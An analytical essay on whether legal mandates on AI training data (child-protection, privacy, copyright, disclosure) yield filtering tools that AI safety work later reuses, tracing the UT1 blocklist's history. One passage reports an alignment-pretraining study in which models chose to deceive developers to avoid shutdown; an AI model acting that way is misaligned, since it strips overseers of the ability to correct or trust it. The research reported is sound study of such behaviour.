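# Whether regulation of training data produces tools that AI safety later uses

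## Training-data tools, the laws that bear on them, and what counts as a spillover

Training data is the material from which an AI model learns. For a large language model, it consists mostly of web pages, along with books, scientific papers and computer code. The whole collection is called the corpus, and the developer feeds in nearly all of it during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Few of the older laws were written with corpora in mind, but many apply to them anyway. Statutes against child sexual abuse material cover images in a corpus as they do images anywhere else. Privacy law restricts the use of personal details, copyright law gives owners some say over copying, and newer statutes require developers to describe what they trained on. Here, a mandate is any law, binding rule or official standard that requires or presses a developer to exclude, scrub, document or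 disclose data.

Complying with rules on training data takes tools such as lists of unwanted web addresses, programs that recognise abusive text, and software that finds and masks bank account numbers. Researchers in AI safety, who work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, use tools that look similar when they try to keep knowledge of dangerous viruses out of a model. Regulation may have prompted the development of tools that safety researchers later adopted. Such an unplanned benefit is called a spillover. If data regulation regularly produces spillovers, anyone assessing a privacy or copyright rule should credit it with some unintended safety benefit, but if spillovers are only occasional, the similarity between the tools is a poor reason to support a rule. No study appears to have tested directly whether regulation led to the tools used in safety work, so the evidence has to come from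 tracing particular tools back to their origins.

### One page on its way into a corpus

A hypothetical page on a gardening society's website contains a member's post on storing and diluting an old pesticide, a table of ratios, the treasurer's email address and telephone number, and the site's standard menu. Two other sites have copied the post. Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the public web, has saved the page, and a developer now wants to train on the archive. Developers prepare such data in different orders, but the steps vary little. *FLUX* (2026), which compares a new pipeline with existing ones, describes the core design of the existing ones as "largely homogeneous".

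The first check looks only at the page's address and compares it with a blocklist, which is a list of web addresses or words that a program uses to remove documents or set them aside for review. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German-first model small enough to run on a phone, used the UT1 blocklist from the University of Toulouse, which has categories for adult sites, advertising, malware, phishing and fake news. The gardening society isn't on any such list, so its page passes whatever the text contains.

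Some pipelines next remove any page that contains a listed obscenity. This could remove a harmless post about garden birds because a bird's name matches a listed word, which is one reason developers disagree about these rules. *FLUX* dropped the bad-words list that came with C4, an early filtered web corpus, and used finer rules that delete single lines. It kept 16 percent more text than a version that rejected whole documents, and a small model trained on the result scored slightly higher on benchmarks (45.45 against 44.24). Other rules changed in the same step, so the list alone may not account for the difference.

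The next filters check language and quality. Simple counting rules discard pages that are very short, full of symbols or repetitive. A classifier, which is a model that assigns documents to categories, picks out the languages the developer wants, and another often scores how closely a page resembles text the developer considers good. The gardening page's table of ratios may count against it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a large open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter) from the company Reflection. Its developers found that the standard counting rules would have removed 80 to 88 percent of the text in each of their technical web collections, and wrote separate rules for each field instead.

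Deduplication means finding and removing repeated or nearly repeated text. The exact method computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each document's text and keeps one document per fingerprint. It misses most copied posts, because a copy usually has a different header, which changes the fingerprint. A fuzzy method then estimates how much wording two documents share and removes near-copies. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, adds a third step that cuts long repeated passages inside documents while keeping at least one occurrence. Together, these steps keep one copy of the pesticide post and remove the menu, if it is long enough, from most of the society's pages.

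The *Olmo 3* pipeline used text from roughly one in eighty of the web documents it started with. It began with 252.6 billion documents. Rules on web address, length, repetition and language left 38.8 billion, removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. After selection by topic and quality, about 3.15 billion contributed text to the final training mix. Reflection removed exact copies first, which reduced its 245 billion pages to 97 billion.

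Personal-data scrubbing detects names, addresses, numbers and similar details so that a program can delete or mask them. *Apertus* (2025), on an openly documented Swiss model, used pattern-matching rules to find email addresses, internet addresses and international bank account numbers, and replaced each with a neutral marker. Those rules would remove the treasurer's email address but leave the telephone number. *Common Corpus* (2025), which describes a large collection of openly usable text, substitutes invented but realistic values so that the sentence still reads naturally. For PDFs, the Olmo developers used a language model to classify each one by document type and by whether its author had meant it for the public. They could then keep a conference paper that names its author's employer and remove a bank statement with the same details. This step removed 4.9 percent of the PDFs.

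A harm classifier then scores the text. Its training examples determine what it catches. The Apertus classifiers learned from text labelled for violence and for racial, religious, sexual and ability bias, and the developers removed the highest-scoring 5 percent of documents in each of nine languages. The pesticide post would pass these classifiers, but one trained to detect chemical-weapons knowledge might well flag it, since many old pesticides belong to the same chemical family as nerve agents. For photographs, a developer can also use a hash list, a set of digital fingerprints of known illegal files, to find copies without storing the files.

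The last tool is the provenance record, which documents where data came from, under what terms, and how the developer processed it. The record can be modest. *Manacá-1B* (2026), on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, gives a table of sources with the subject area, size and licence of each, and notes where the developers decided to skip a deduplication step. A record also lets developers remove data later. The Apertus developers checked the January 2025 robots.txt files, which tell crawlers what they may copy, for about two million leading web domains. They then deleted material dating back to 2013 from sites that had since refused AI crawlers. This removed about 8 percent of the English text and 4 percent of the rest, and it was possible only because the corpus had kept each document's address. The check did not cover sites too small to rank among those domains.

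### What the law asks for

Some laws forbid certain content. Section 2252A of the U.S. Code, *Certain activities relating to material constituting or containing child pornography*, makes it a crime to knowingly receive or distribute such material, including by computer. The law doesn't specify a filter or fingerprint list, so a developer who scrapes images has to work out how to avoid the material.

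Other mandates require a process. Article 53(1)(c) of the European Union's AI Act, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) summarises it, requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting copyright owners' opt-outs. This duty does not determine what the corpus contains, because a developer may follow the procedure and still train on a great deal of copyrighted text whose owners never objected.

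A disclosure duty requires developers only to provide information. California's *Civil Code section 3111* requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data on their websites, including a high-level summary of the datasets. OpenAI published its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) to meet a similar duty in the AI Act. A single set of rules can impose more than one kind of duty. China's standards for generative AI services, for example, combine a content ban with prescribed checks on the corpus.

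These duties would likely create demand for different tools. A ban creates demand for detectors, a process duty creates demand for crawlers that obey instructions and for records of what they did, and a disclosure duty creates demand for documents. But a mandate need not produce anything new. The law changed what the TildeOpen developers did and wrote down, but it added little to the available tools. The developers did no crawling themselves. They relied on the suppliers of existing datasets to have honoured the opt-outs, and they filtered out web addresses on a blocklist, a technique that long predates the AI Act.

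### Four tests for a spillover

A spillover is a tool, method or skill that someone built because of a legal duty and that someone later used for a safety purpose the duty did not cover. A claimed case has to pass four tests:

1. A mandate existed.
2. Someone built, funded or enlarged the tool because of that mandate.
3. Someone later used the tool for a safety purpose outside the mandate.
4. Without the mandate, the tool would have come later or not at all.

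Dates usually show whether a mandate existed early enough to have prompted a tool. Motive is much harder to establish, because developers give different reasons for the same operation. The Olmo developers justify deduplication on the grounds that it makes training more efficient. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes another openly licensed corpus, cites both better models and less memorisation, where a model reproduces its training text word for word. OpenAI (2025) presents deduplication in a privacy brochure as a way to reduce the chance that a model learns about private individuals. All three explanations may be sincere, and a developer with two good reasons to build a tool would probably have built it for either one alone.

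A stated legal purpose may not explain all of a model's data filtering. *EngGPT2* (2026), on a model from the company Engineering, gives compliance with the AI Act as the objective of its filtering. But the suppliers of its datasets had already done the deduplication, language identification and general safety filtering, so only the copyright safeguards that Engineering added are candidates for the second test. OpenAI's August 2026 account of the GPT-5.6 models mentions data quality, risk, personal information and sexual content involving minors in a single paragraph, and an outsider cannot tell which of these concerns led to which filter.

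The third test excludes much useful work. In a leaflet on user safety, OpenAI (2025) says that it filters child sexual abuse material out of training data. It says it also detects and reports such material in its products, using a classifier from the organisation Thorn and blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation. This work extends well beyond the training data, but it still serves the purpose of the criminal law, so it counts as compliance. If OpenAI had adapted the same classifier to recognise instructions for making a nerve agent, the purpose would be new.

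The fourth test asks what people would have built, and when, without the mandate. Nobody can observe this, so the best available evidence is indirect, such as whether the tool existed before the law, whether developers in places without the law also built it, and whether ordinary commercial motives would have been enough. Deduplication may fail on commercial motives, because it reduces computing costs. A tool passes the test if it would have arrived later without the law, but the length of the delay matters, since bringing a tool forward by five years does more for safety than bringing it forward by five weeks.

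### What carries over, and for what purpose

Objects such as lists, code and sets of labelled examples are the easiest things to trace, because they have names and version numbers and people who reuse them tend to say so. For example, the Apertus developers trained their toxicity classifiers on labelled text from PleIAs, the company behind *Common Corpus*. This transfer is documented, but it is not a spillover, because both projects were cleaning a corpus, partly for legal reasons.

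AI safety researchers can reuse a method from compliance work without reusing any files. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), an experiment in removing dangerous knowledge from open-weight models, used a blocklist to pick out suspect documents and a classifier to decide which of them to remove. This saves compute because the classifier, the more demanding step, checks only the documents that the blocklist flags. But the design is obvious and has precedents in any field where people sort large amounts of text, so its resemblance to a compliance filter is weak evidence that it came from one. A claim that a method carried over needs support from a citation, a shared author or some other link.

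Spillovers can also happen through an organisation's staff and routines. OpenAI's privacy brochure describes Privacy Filter, a tool that the company's privacy engineering team built to mask personal information in training data. It is meant to distinguish an official business address from a private person's contact details. A company with such a team has people who know how to run a classifier over a very large corpus and how to notice when it removes too much. That experience could plausibly help colleagues who want to remove other kinds of content. This may be the most common form of spillover, but it may also have the least evidence, because outsiders can see at most an employee changing jobs.

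The purpose of the inherited tool also matters. A safety use reduces what a model knows about dangerous subjects or how much harmful output it produces. The subjects of most concern are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and knowledge that helps to make them. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives two cases from biology. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a model of proteins, excluded a large set of viral proteins, and the model became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in such proteins but hardly worse at anything else. Both are clear safety uses, but they are not evidence of spillovers unless someone finds that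 a legal mandate led to the tools.

An alignment use shapes a model's dispositions, meaning how it tends to act and what it appears to value, regardless of what it knows. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave badly partly because they are trained on so much text about AI systems behaving badly. They used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI from a corpus, which cut about 9 percent of the documents, and trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on the rest. They then gave it scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving its developers to avoid a shutdown. The filtered model chose the misaligned action 31 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for a model trained on the unfiltered corpus. A model trained on the unfiltered corpus plus invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, which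 made up about 1 percent of the total, chose it only 9 percent of the time. Those documents depicted situations similar to the ones in the test, but the improvement was about as large on questions for which the researchers had written no documents (from 40 percent to 6). This result is somewhat discouraging for spillovers, because bans and privacy rules lead mainly to tools for removing data, and removal was the less effective method here.

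A tool for removing data can also serve an alignment purpose if it is used to select documents for other treatment. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, ran a harm classifier with a scale from 0 to 5 over some 500 million documents. In one training run, they excluded everything that scored 3 or more from what the model learned. In others, they kept those documents and inserted short first-person reflections into them and into an equal quantity of harmless text. Another model wrote the reflections according to a set of principles. The models trained with reflections resisted attempts to provoke harmful answers better than the filtered model did. The same classifier thus had a safety use in the first run and an alignment use in the others, so its use can't be determined from its name or origin.

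Gains in model quality alone belong to neither category. Deduplication that saves computing time and filters that raise benchmark scores are useful, but neither in itself makes a model safer. A single tool can serve both quality and safety. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model that scores each document for safety alongside factual accuracy, coherence, grammar and several other properties. If a mandate paid for that scorer and it were later used only to find better-written text, the benefit would not be a safety spillover.

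### An invented case

Suppose a country forbids AI developers to train on leaked medical records. A company there pays for a classifier that recognises clinical text and cites the new law in its budget papers as the reason. Two years later, its safety team adapts the classifier to find laboratory protocols for growing dangerous bacteria, and removes them from the next training corpus. So far, this looks like a strong example of a spillover, because the law prompted the spending and the company reused the tool itself for a safety purpose well outside patient privacy.

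Now suppose a university in another country, with no such law, had released an equally good classifier for free a month after the company finished its own. The university wanted better medical text for a teaching model and had never heard of the leaked records. Without the mandate, the safety team would have downloaded the university's version and removed the same protocols on the same day. The case passes the first three tests but fails the fourth. If the university had released its classifier three years later instead, the case would pass all four, and the law would deserve credit for saving the safety team a year of waiting.

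## Three views of what regulation contributes

Economists and lawyers have argued for decades about whether regulation encourages innovation or holds it back. Most of that debate concerns pollution, and none of its main participants set out to explain where filters for training data come from. Their arguments still suggest three views of what regulation contributes to AI safety. The supply view is that mandates give safety researchers tools they would otherwise have lacked or waited for. The no-difference view is that developers would have built the same tools anyway, because they want better models, lower costs and fewer scandals. The diversion view is that compliance takes money and skilled people away from safety work. No single writer holds any of these views in full. More than one can be true, since a law could give one company a useful classifier and waste the time of another company's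 safety team.

### Why a rule might lead to an invention

The supply view starts from induced innovation, an idea that *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) traces to the economist John Hicks in 1932. When something becomes more expensive, firms look for inventions that let them use less of it. A legal duty can also prompt invention. If a company risks prosecution whenever a certain kind of file enters its training data, it has a reason to pay for a program that finds such files.

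Michael Porter, a professor of business strategy at Harvard, went further in 1991 and argued that strict environmental rules often make firms more competitive. Porter and van der Linde (1995) set out the case at length in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*. One of their examples is Raytheon, an electronics manufacturer that had to stop cleaning circuit boards with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its scientists at first thought this impossible, but they eventually adopted a reusable cleaning agent that cost less to run and improved the average quality of the boards.

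Other economists split Porter's claim into parts to test it. In the weak version of the Porter hypothesis, well-designed rules prompt innovation, which may or may not be good for the firm. In the strong version, the innovation often more than repays the cost of compliance. In the narrow version, rules that set a goal and leave the method open prompt more innovation than rules that prescribe a technology.

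The weak version has better evidence. Ambec and colleagues describe a study by Jaffe and Palmer in which a 1 percent rise in firms' pollution-control costs was associated with a 0.15 percent rise in their research spending. The evidence for the strong version is weaker. Lanoie and Ambec tested all three versions in *Environmental policy, innovation and performance*, using a survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven countries. Stricter rules were associated with more environmental innovation, which improved business performance, but the rules also hurt performance directly, and by more than the innovation improved it. The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* cites critics' figures that the United States spent about $102 billion on pollution control in 1992 and saved less than $2 billion.

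A safety spillover needs only the weak version, since a privacy law could cost developers far more than it ever saves them and still lead them to build a classifier that a safety team finds useful. But the weak version is not sufficient, because a spillover also requires someone to reuse the invention for another purpose. Porter and van der Linde distinguish innovations that only make compliance cheaper from those that also improve the product, and a tool of the first kind may never be used for anything but compliance.

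Their best evidence for reuse is a study of ten makers of printed circuit boards, in which pollution-control staff initiated 13 of 33 major changes to the production process. Twelve of those 13 changes cut costs and eight improved quality. Staff hired to deal with waste had evidently learned things that were useful elsewhere in production, much as privacy engineers might learn things about a corpus that help a safety team. Porter and van der Linde concede in a footnote that no number of cases can prove that companies can always innovate in this way.

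The patent evidence is also consistent with the diversion view. Jaffe and Palmer found no significant link between pollution-control costs and the total number of patents. Most of the later studies that Ambec and colleagues review counted only environmental patents, and found that these rose with regulation. One explanation is that inventors moved to the regulated problem from other problems. That shift might satisfy a government that wanted cleaner air, but a safety researcher would want to know which problems the inventors had left.

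### When regulation is likely to help

In *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, Meyers and de Streel (2026) set out conditions under which they expect rules to encourage innovation. They wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members are regulators and companies. Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that supported the project. The paper is about innovation and competitiveness in general, so applying its conditions to training data takes some inference.

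The most important condition is a real market failure, meaning a reason why firms would invest too little on their own. Training data seems to meet it. If a model repeats a private person's telephone number, the harm falls mainly on that person, not the developer. Developers may also hesitate to pay for a tool that their competitors can copy. Ambec and colleagues describe economic models in which firms underinvest for this reason, and a rule forcing them all to adopt the technology leaves them all better off.

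Firms also need a credible alternative to what they do now. According to Meyers and de Streel, carbon pricing worked because companies could increasingly switch to renewable energy and other cleaner technologies. Without those, it would have acted mostly as a tax. Developers have plausible ways to keep certain files out of a corpus. Removing one person's details from a finished model is harder, and a developer required to do it may pay lawyers instead.

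Regulation contributes most when it is moderately strict. Studies of environmental rules often find that lax ones impose paperwork without changing what firms do, while very strict ones lead firms to leave the market. For training data, a vague disclosure duty might produce a document but no tool. A very severe ban might lead a developer to drop every image from a risky website, which requires no classifier. If that is right, duties that force developers to separate acceptable from unacceptable material within the same source should produce the most useful tools.

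Meyers and de Streel also want firms to have enough time to adapt, but not so much that they spend it lobbying for delay, and they want flexibility in how firms comply. The American ban on child sexual abuse material gives firms that flexibility, whereas Chinese standards that prescribe checks on a corpus leave them less room to develop new methods.

The effect of regulation also depends on which firms have to comply. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a mathematical model of a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company that adapts it. In the model, weak safety rules for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than no rules would, whereas suitable standards for both companies improve safety and performance. Rules on training data fall mainly on the company that builds the general system, so they avoid the arrangement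 that backfires. But unlike the standards in the model, they rarely set a minimum level of safety for the product.

None of this shows that digital rules have the same effect as environmental ones. Meyers and de Streel found very little literature on whether the Porter hypothesis applies to digital regulation. In the best-known case, European lawmakers hoped that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would create a thriving European privacy technology industry, but the United States now leads that field. A safety researcher might not care where the tools are made. However, Meyers and de Streel credit the American lead largely to risk-tolerant investors and flexible labour law, so that lead is poor evidence that the GDPR prompted the tools.

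### The cost of adding one more target

Spillovers might be unusually likely with training data because a developer pays much of the cost of a filtering pipeline only once, however many kinds of content the pipeline looks for. That cost covers extracting and storing the text, running a model over billions of documents and checking what the filters removed by mistake. After that, looking for one more kind of content may be cheap.

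Let *F* be the cost of the shared pipeline and *c* the cost of adding one target. A safety team without a pipeline pays *F* + *c* to filter out dangerous biology, while a team whose company already has one for compliance pays only *c*. If the team is willing to spend up to *b*, the existing pipeline changes its decision only when *b* lies between *c* and *F* + *c*. Suppose, for illustration, that the pipeline costs $5 million and an extra target costs $300,000. A team willing to spend $1 million would build the biology filter only at a company that already had the pipeline. A team willing to spend $10 million would build it at any company, so the mandate would save that team money but wouldn't add a filter.

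This argument is inferred from how pipelines work, and published costs to test it against are hard to find. One weakness is that developers already pay for most of the pipeline to get better text, so a mandate can be credited only with what it added, such as a step that masks personal details.

The extra target may also take more work than it seems. Software for running classifiers is easy to reuse, but a privacy project doesn't supply the examples needed to train a classifier to recognise nerve agents. Someone with the right expertise has to write or check those. When the target is rare, the flagged documents can also be mostly false alarms. Suppose that one document in 100,000 describes something dangerous and that a classifier wrongly flags one harmless document in 1,000. A corpus of 10 billion documents would contain 100,000 dangerous ones, and the classifier would flag about 10 million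 harmless ones. The pipeline can delete all of these overnight, but a biologist has to judge whether losing them matters.

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) proposed that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators, partly because governments have little money to invest in new regulatory tools. Their proposal concerned tools for overseeing AI, not filters for training data. But if public money for safety tools is equally short, a mandate that makes companies pay for similar tools could provide some of the missing funding.

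### Tools that would have come anyway

Porter's critics asked why a firm would need a law to make it do something profitable. Porter and van der Linde report the usual joke that nobody finds $10 bills on the ground because someone would already have picked them up. Meyers and de Streel start with similar scepticism, assuming that in many markets firms need no extra incentive to pursue innovations that are already profitable.

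Filtering training data often benefits AI developers by saving computing time, improving benchmark scores or avoiding scandals. No developer appears to have said publicly that the law had no influence on its filters, so the no-difference view is an inference from these incentives and from the reasons developers give for particular tools.

One of Porter and van der Linde's own sources supports this view. The research organisation INFORM looked at 181 changes that 29 chemical plants had made to produce less waste, and found that only one had raised net costs. Among the plants' motives, the cost of waste disposal came first and environmental regulation second. On this evidence, most of the plants had a good commercial reason to act. But the two motives are hard to separate, because rules on waste had probably made disposal more expensive. Commercial and legal motives are also hard to separate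 in scandals over training data. A developer that filters out illegal images to protect its reputation is still responding partly to the law, since the images would damage its reputation less if they were legal.

If the tools come before the regulation, lawmakers mostly adopt what already exists, as the TildeOpen developers' blocklist suggests. CERRE's advice would make this more common, because lawmakers who wait until firms have a credible alternative will usually be regulating after someone has invented it. In those cases regulation doesn't cause the invention, but it can still spread the tool or make it cheaper, as carbon pricing did for clean energy.

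Methods developed for safety can also be used later for compliance. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) mentions Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers published in 2022 as a way to make models less harmful. In this method, AI systems supervise other AI systems according to a written set of principles. The European Parliament's archive unit has since stated that the method "ensures" that a model follows its rules, and the Parliament has described a system as designed in "compliance" with it. Yew and Judge object that such language lets the method substitute for human oversight. Here a safety method was used in official assurances, but no law required it, and one case can't show that methods usually move from safety to compliance.

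Porter and van der Linde answer the joke about $10 bills by arguing that managers have limited attention and poor information. Firms that joined Green Lights, a voluntary American programme, agreed to examine their electricity use and received advice in return. Nearly 80 percent of the lighting improvements they reported paid for themselves within two years, yet the firms had not made them before joining. Ambec and colleagues add that a manager may keep postponing a worthwhile investment because the cost comes now and the benefit later. AI developers could put off building a useful data filter for years in the same way, and a legal deadline would then make them build it sooner.

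The order of events may also mislead about what regulation caused. Meyers and de Streel note that the threat of regulation alone sometimes stimulates innovation, when firms are confident about what is coming. A filter built a year before a law took effect may therefore be partly a result of the law, and a historian would have to check whether the developer was already preparing for it.

### Compliance that displaces safety work

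The diversion view applies the idea of opportunity cost, which is what someone gives up by choosing one thing over another. Levine's *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation* (2025), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, uses this idea to argue for restraint by American states and cities. Levine counts the cost of administering a rule and the output that firms lose in the short run, as well as the products and inventions that never appear in the long run. A research budget is limited, so each project that a rule requires may displace another.

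Levine supports this by comparing the United States with Europe. Of the 50 largest technology firms by market value, 36 are American and three are European, and he calls European regulation "a key culprit". The comparison can't isolate the effect of regulation, though. Meyers and de Streel share some of his worries about European rules, but they also point to Europe's shallower capital markets and stricter labour laws. Gray and Shadbegian's study of American paper mills, summarised by Ambec and colleagues, gives more direct evidence. It found that stricter air and water rules tended to shift the mills' investment from productivity to pollution control.

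Levine writes about lost products, but his argument could plausibly extend to lost safety research. An engineer who spends a month running a classifier over a very large corpus to find copyrighted books cannot spend that month looking for instructions on growing pathogens. If few people have the skill to do this work, each new compliance task delays something else. But a company might meet a new duty by hiring more people, many of them lawyers who would never have worked on safety. When critics said that environmental spending would crowd out better investments, Porter and van der Linde similarly replied that this spending was a small share of total investment, such as 3.3 percent of capital investment in the American paint and coatings industry in 1989. Without comparable figures for AI developers, any estimate of how much safety work compliance displaces is a guess.

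Regulation may also reward visible procedure over results. Meyers and de Streel complain that firms, and tacitly some regulators, treat official guidance as the only sure way to comply, even when a rule was meant to let firms choose their own method. Porter and van der Linde give an extreme example from Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites. Of the money that insurers paid out on Superfund claims between 1986 and 1989, 88 percent went on legal and administrative costs and 12 percent on cleaning up sites. A data rule could also favour procedure over results if regulators can easily check whether a developer has published a summary but not whether its filter works.

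An effective compliance filter may still target the wrong content for AI safety. Months spent honouring publishers' opt-outs would improve a developer's records of web addresses and licences but teach its staff little about recognising a dangerous protocol. Porter and van der Linde acknowledge a similar limit on their own theory. American firms became expert at cleaning up abandoned waste sites, but they could sell that expertise abroad only if other countries adopted similar rules.

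Removing data rules would not necessarily produce more safety work. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) rejects the broader belief that a country can make itself secure by dismantling safety oversight and winning the AI race. He argues that the security problems are real but require stronger regulation. He writes about rivalry between countries, but a similar doubt applies inside a company. Managers who no longer had to pay for a privacy filter might give the money to the safety team or spend it on training a larger model.

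### Safety tools as a way around regulation

Yew and Judge separately argue that companies can use protective technology to resist regulation. They borrow legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 distinction between avoiding a law and changing it. As an example of avoidance, they describe a 2018 deal in which Google and Mastercard compared encrypted records to learn whether people who saw an online advertisement later bought the product in a shop. Google could say that neither company saw the other's personal data, but it still learned more about its users. In its 2021 comments on a draft of the AI Act, Google argued that privacy technologies could make it impossible to show compliance with some dataset requirements.

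Companies can try to change the law by promoting their own evaluations and safety frameworks as a rigorous alternative to binding rules, while arguing that the science is too young for strict legislation. Yew and Judge don't argue that the tools necessarily fail to protect people. An encryption method, for example, can keep personal data private and also help a company escape a duty.

A tool's origin is harder to judge when a developer adopts it to escape a mandate, because the mandate still prompted the work and the tool may still prove useful for safety. One possible case is synthetic data, which is artificial data often generated by another AI model. Yew and Judge describe it as a way to avoid rules on consent, privacy and copyright. In an experiment by Tice and colleagues, synthetic documents reduced misaligned choices more than filtering did. If legal pressure had encouraged developers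 to become good at producing such documents, avoiding the law would have helped alignment more than complying with it did. But nobody seems to have documented that link, and developers have other reasons to use synthetic data, including a shortage of real text.

### Where the three views part

The three views differ on whether the law caused the tool to be developed, whether the tool works on safety targets, and whether the pattern recurs. On each point, different evidence would count against each view.

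The supply view's causal claim would be weaker if the tool was older than the law or appeared just as early where the law did not apply. The no-difference view would be weaker if company records showed that managers had rejected a filter as too expensive and then paid for it once a law was coming, or if comparable developers without such a law still lacked the filter years later. The diversion view could be right whether or not the law caused the tool, because a law can cause a tool to be built and still waste people's time. Budget evidence that a company hired new people for compliance while its safety team kept its staff and projects would count against the diversion view.

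A tool that exists because of regulation may still be of little use for safety. The supply view loses most of its appeal if a compliance filter misses most dangerous material and a safety team has to replace both its examples and its software. If the filter works well, the no-difference view could still be right, because developers might have built the same tool without the law. That view would be harder to hold if compliance tools did clearly better on safety targets than tools that developers had built only to improve their models, which would suggest that the law added something ordinary incentives had not. The diversion view holds that compliance work goes into the wrong content. The strongest evidence against it would be a compliance filter that removed dangerous knowledge after a few days' adjustment and did little damage to the rest of the corpus.

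A single good case might be luck, so it matters whether such cases recur. The supply view would apply only to rare events if a search across many mandates turned up just two or three spillovers, or if all of them came from one unusual kind of law. The no-difference view would look weak if useful tools repeatedly appeared soon after new duties, and appeared first among the developers who had to comply. The diversion view would look weak if developers under heavier data rules regularly did as much safety work as similar developers under lighter ones. That comparison would have to account for size, because large companies can more easily afford both a compliance department and a safety team.

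## Child-protection lists that became training-data filters

Two kinds of list that developers use to clean training data have histories in child protection. One is the UT1 blocklist from Toulouse, which French schools adopted in the 2000s to keep pupils away from pornography. The other is the hash list of known child abuse images. Both are older than today's large language models, and their histories are documented well enough to trace, so they are good places to look for a spillover.

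### A university with a slow connection

UT1 takes its name from Université Toulouse 1. Fabrice Prigent, who maintains it, described the university's filtering to a meeting of French computer-security specialists in November 2005. Bonnetain (2005), in *Réunion du 28 novembre 2005*, recorded that the university first needed a filter in 1997, when it had a single 256-kilobit-per-second line and nearly 30 percent of the traffic was going to sites it considered unsuitable. By 2005 it also had legal reasons, because some students enrolled before they turned 18 and it had to protect them from pornography. The slides from Prigent's talk, OSSIR's *Le filtrage de la navigation Internet*, list bandwidth first and law second, followed by productivity and security.

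The list then had about 604,000 entries, and a program searched the web for new ones, adding up to 300 a day. Prigent acknowledged that such a list blocks only what it already contains, but his server could check 15,000 addresses a second, whereas software that read the text of a page could take a second for each one. At those speeds, checking the addresses of 832 million pages would take about 15 hours, and reading the pages could take 26 years. Computers have improved since, but this difference in speed is still a good reason for developers to check addresses first.

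In February 2004 the French education ministry issued circular 2004-035 on pupils' use of the internet. In May 2005 the ministry told a member of the Assemblée nationale, in its reply to *Question écrite n° 59854*, that the circular required schools to install filters and that schools could usefully rely on the Toulouse list, which it called a national reference. Neither the ministry nor Prigent dated the first version of the list, but it probably existed before the circular if it had that reputation a year later. The ministry's *La sécurité des mineurs à l'école* put the budget for the whole plan at €7.5 million for 2004–2005. By April 2005, in three quarters of the country's education districts, at least 90 percent of schools had a filter.

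In May 2016, answering the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 90445*, the government presented the Toulouse lists as an example of the education system's work to meet its legal duties to protect minors. Prigent's account is better evidence of why the lists were created, since he maintained them and was speaking eleven years earlier. Someone who read only the government's answer might conclude that the law had produced them.

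The circular could still have enlarged the list. The ministry gave schools an address where they could propose pages to add or remove, and thousands of schools now had a reason to use it. But no published figures seem to show how many entries came from them. In notes distributed with the list, Prigent credits the robot, outside databases and a number of named volunteers, including people with addresses at an Australian university and in the Belgian military. According to the notes, the list had 1,996,149 adult domains in January 2020. Growth from 604,000 entries to that number averages about 270 a day, which the robot could have managed alone at the top of its 2005 range. The list then more than doubled in about three years, long after the circular.

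### How the list reached AI developers

An early and well-documented use in a training corpus comes from France. In *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus*, Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2022) describe a new version of OSCAR, a multilingual web corpus from the national computing institute Inria. They introduce UT1 as a collection that schools usually use to control internet access, so they knew where it came from. They used it to label adult documents but didn't delete them, so whoever trained a model on the corpus could decide whether to remove them.

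Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) used the UT1 list to remove pages from RefinedWeb, the English web corpus behind the Falcon models. The models come from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, where French rules for schools do not apply. According to *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, the team checked web addresses because classifiers that read the text can remove too much writing by and about minorities, and lists of obscene words can remove medical and legal pages. They took about 4.6 million entries from UT1, of which 99 percent were adult sites. The rest covered phishing, gambling, dating, hate and a few other categories.

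The developers tested the list on 832 million pages and found 6.04 million matches, or 0.73 percent. Some entries matched only one page, while one matched 79,000. The developers inspected every entry that matched more than 4,000 pages and found several harmless ones, including blogging platforms and news sites about popular culture. Fewer than 100 domains were wrongly listed, but they accounted for a significant share of the pages the list removed.

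The RefinedWeb team doesn't give the exact share, but a hypothetical example shows how a few errors could matter. Suppose that 50 harmless domains had 20,000 matching pages each. They would make up about a thousandth of 1 percent of the list but cause a million removals, about a sixth of the total. If the filter had blocked a popular blogging platform, students would have complained quickly to a network administrator in Toulouse. (Prigent reported about one complaint a week.) Nobody complains when a page goes missing from a corpus, so developers have to look for such errors themselves. The RefinedWeb team looked only at the entries with the most matches, so mistakes about smaller sites would have stayed in the list.

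*Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (Okazaki, Hattori and colleagues, 2024) then took the UT1 list from RefinedWeb, which it cites. The Japanese team doubted that the list covered Japanese sites well enough, so it also blocked any site where more than 0.1 percent of pages named a dating site, or more than 0.5 percent contained expressions from its own list of harmful terms. The whole filtering step, which also excluded Wikipedia and the forum 5ch, removed 12.4 million of 185.8 million pages, or 6.7 percent.

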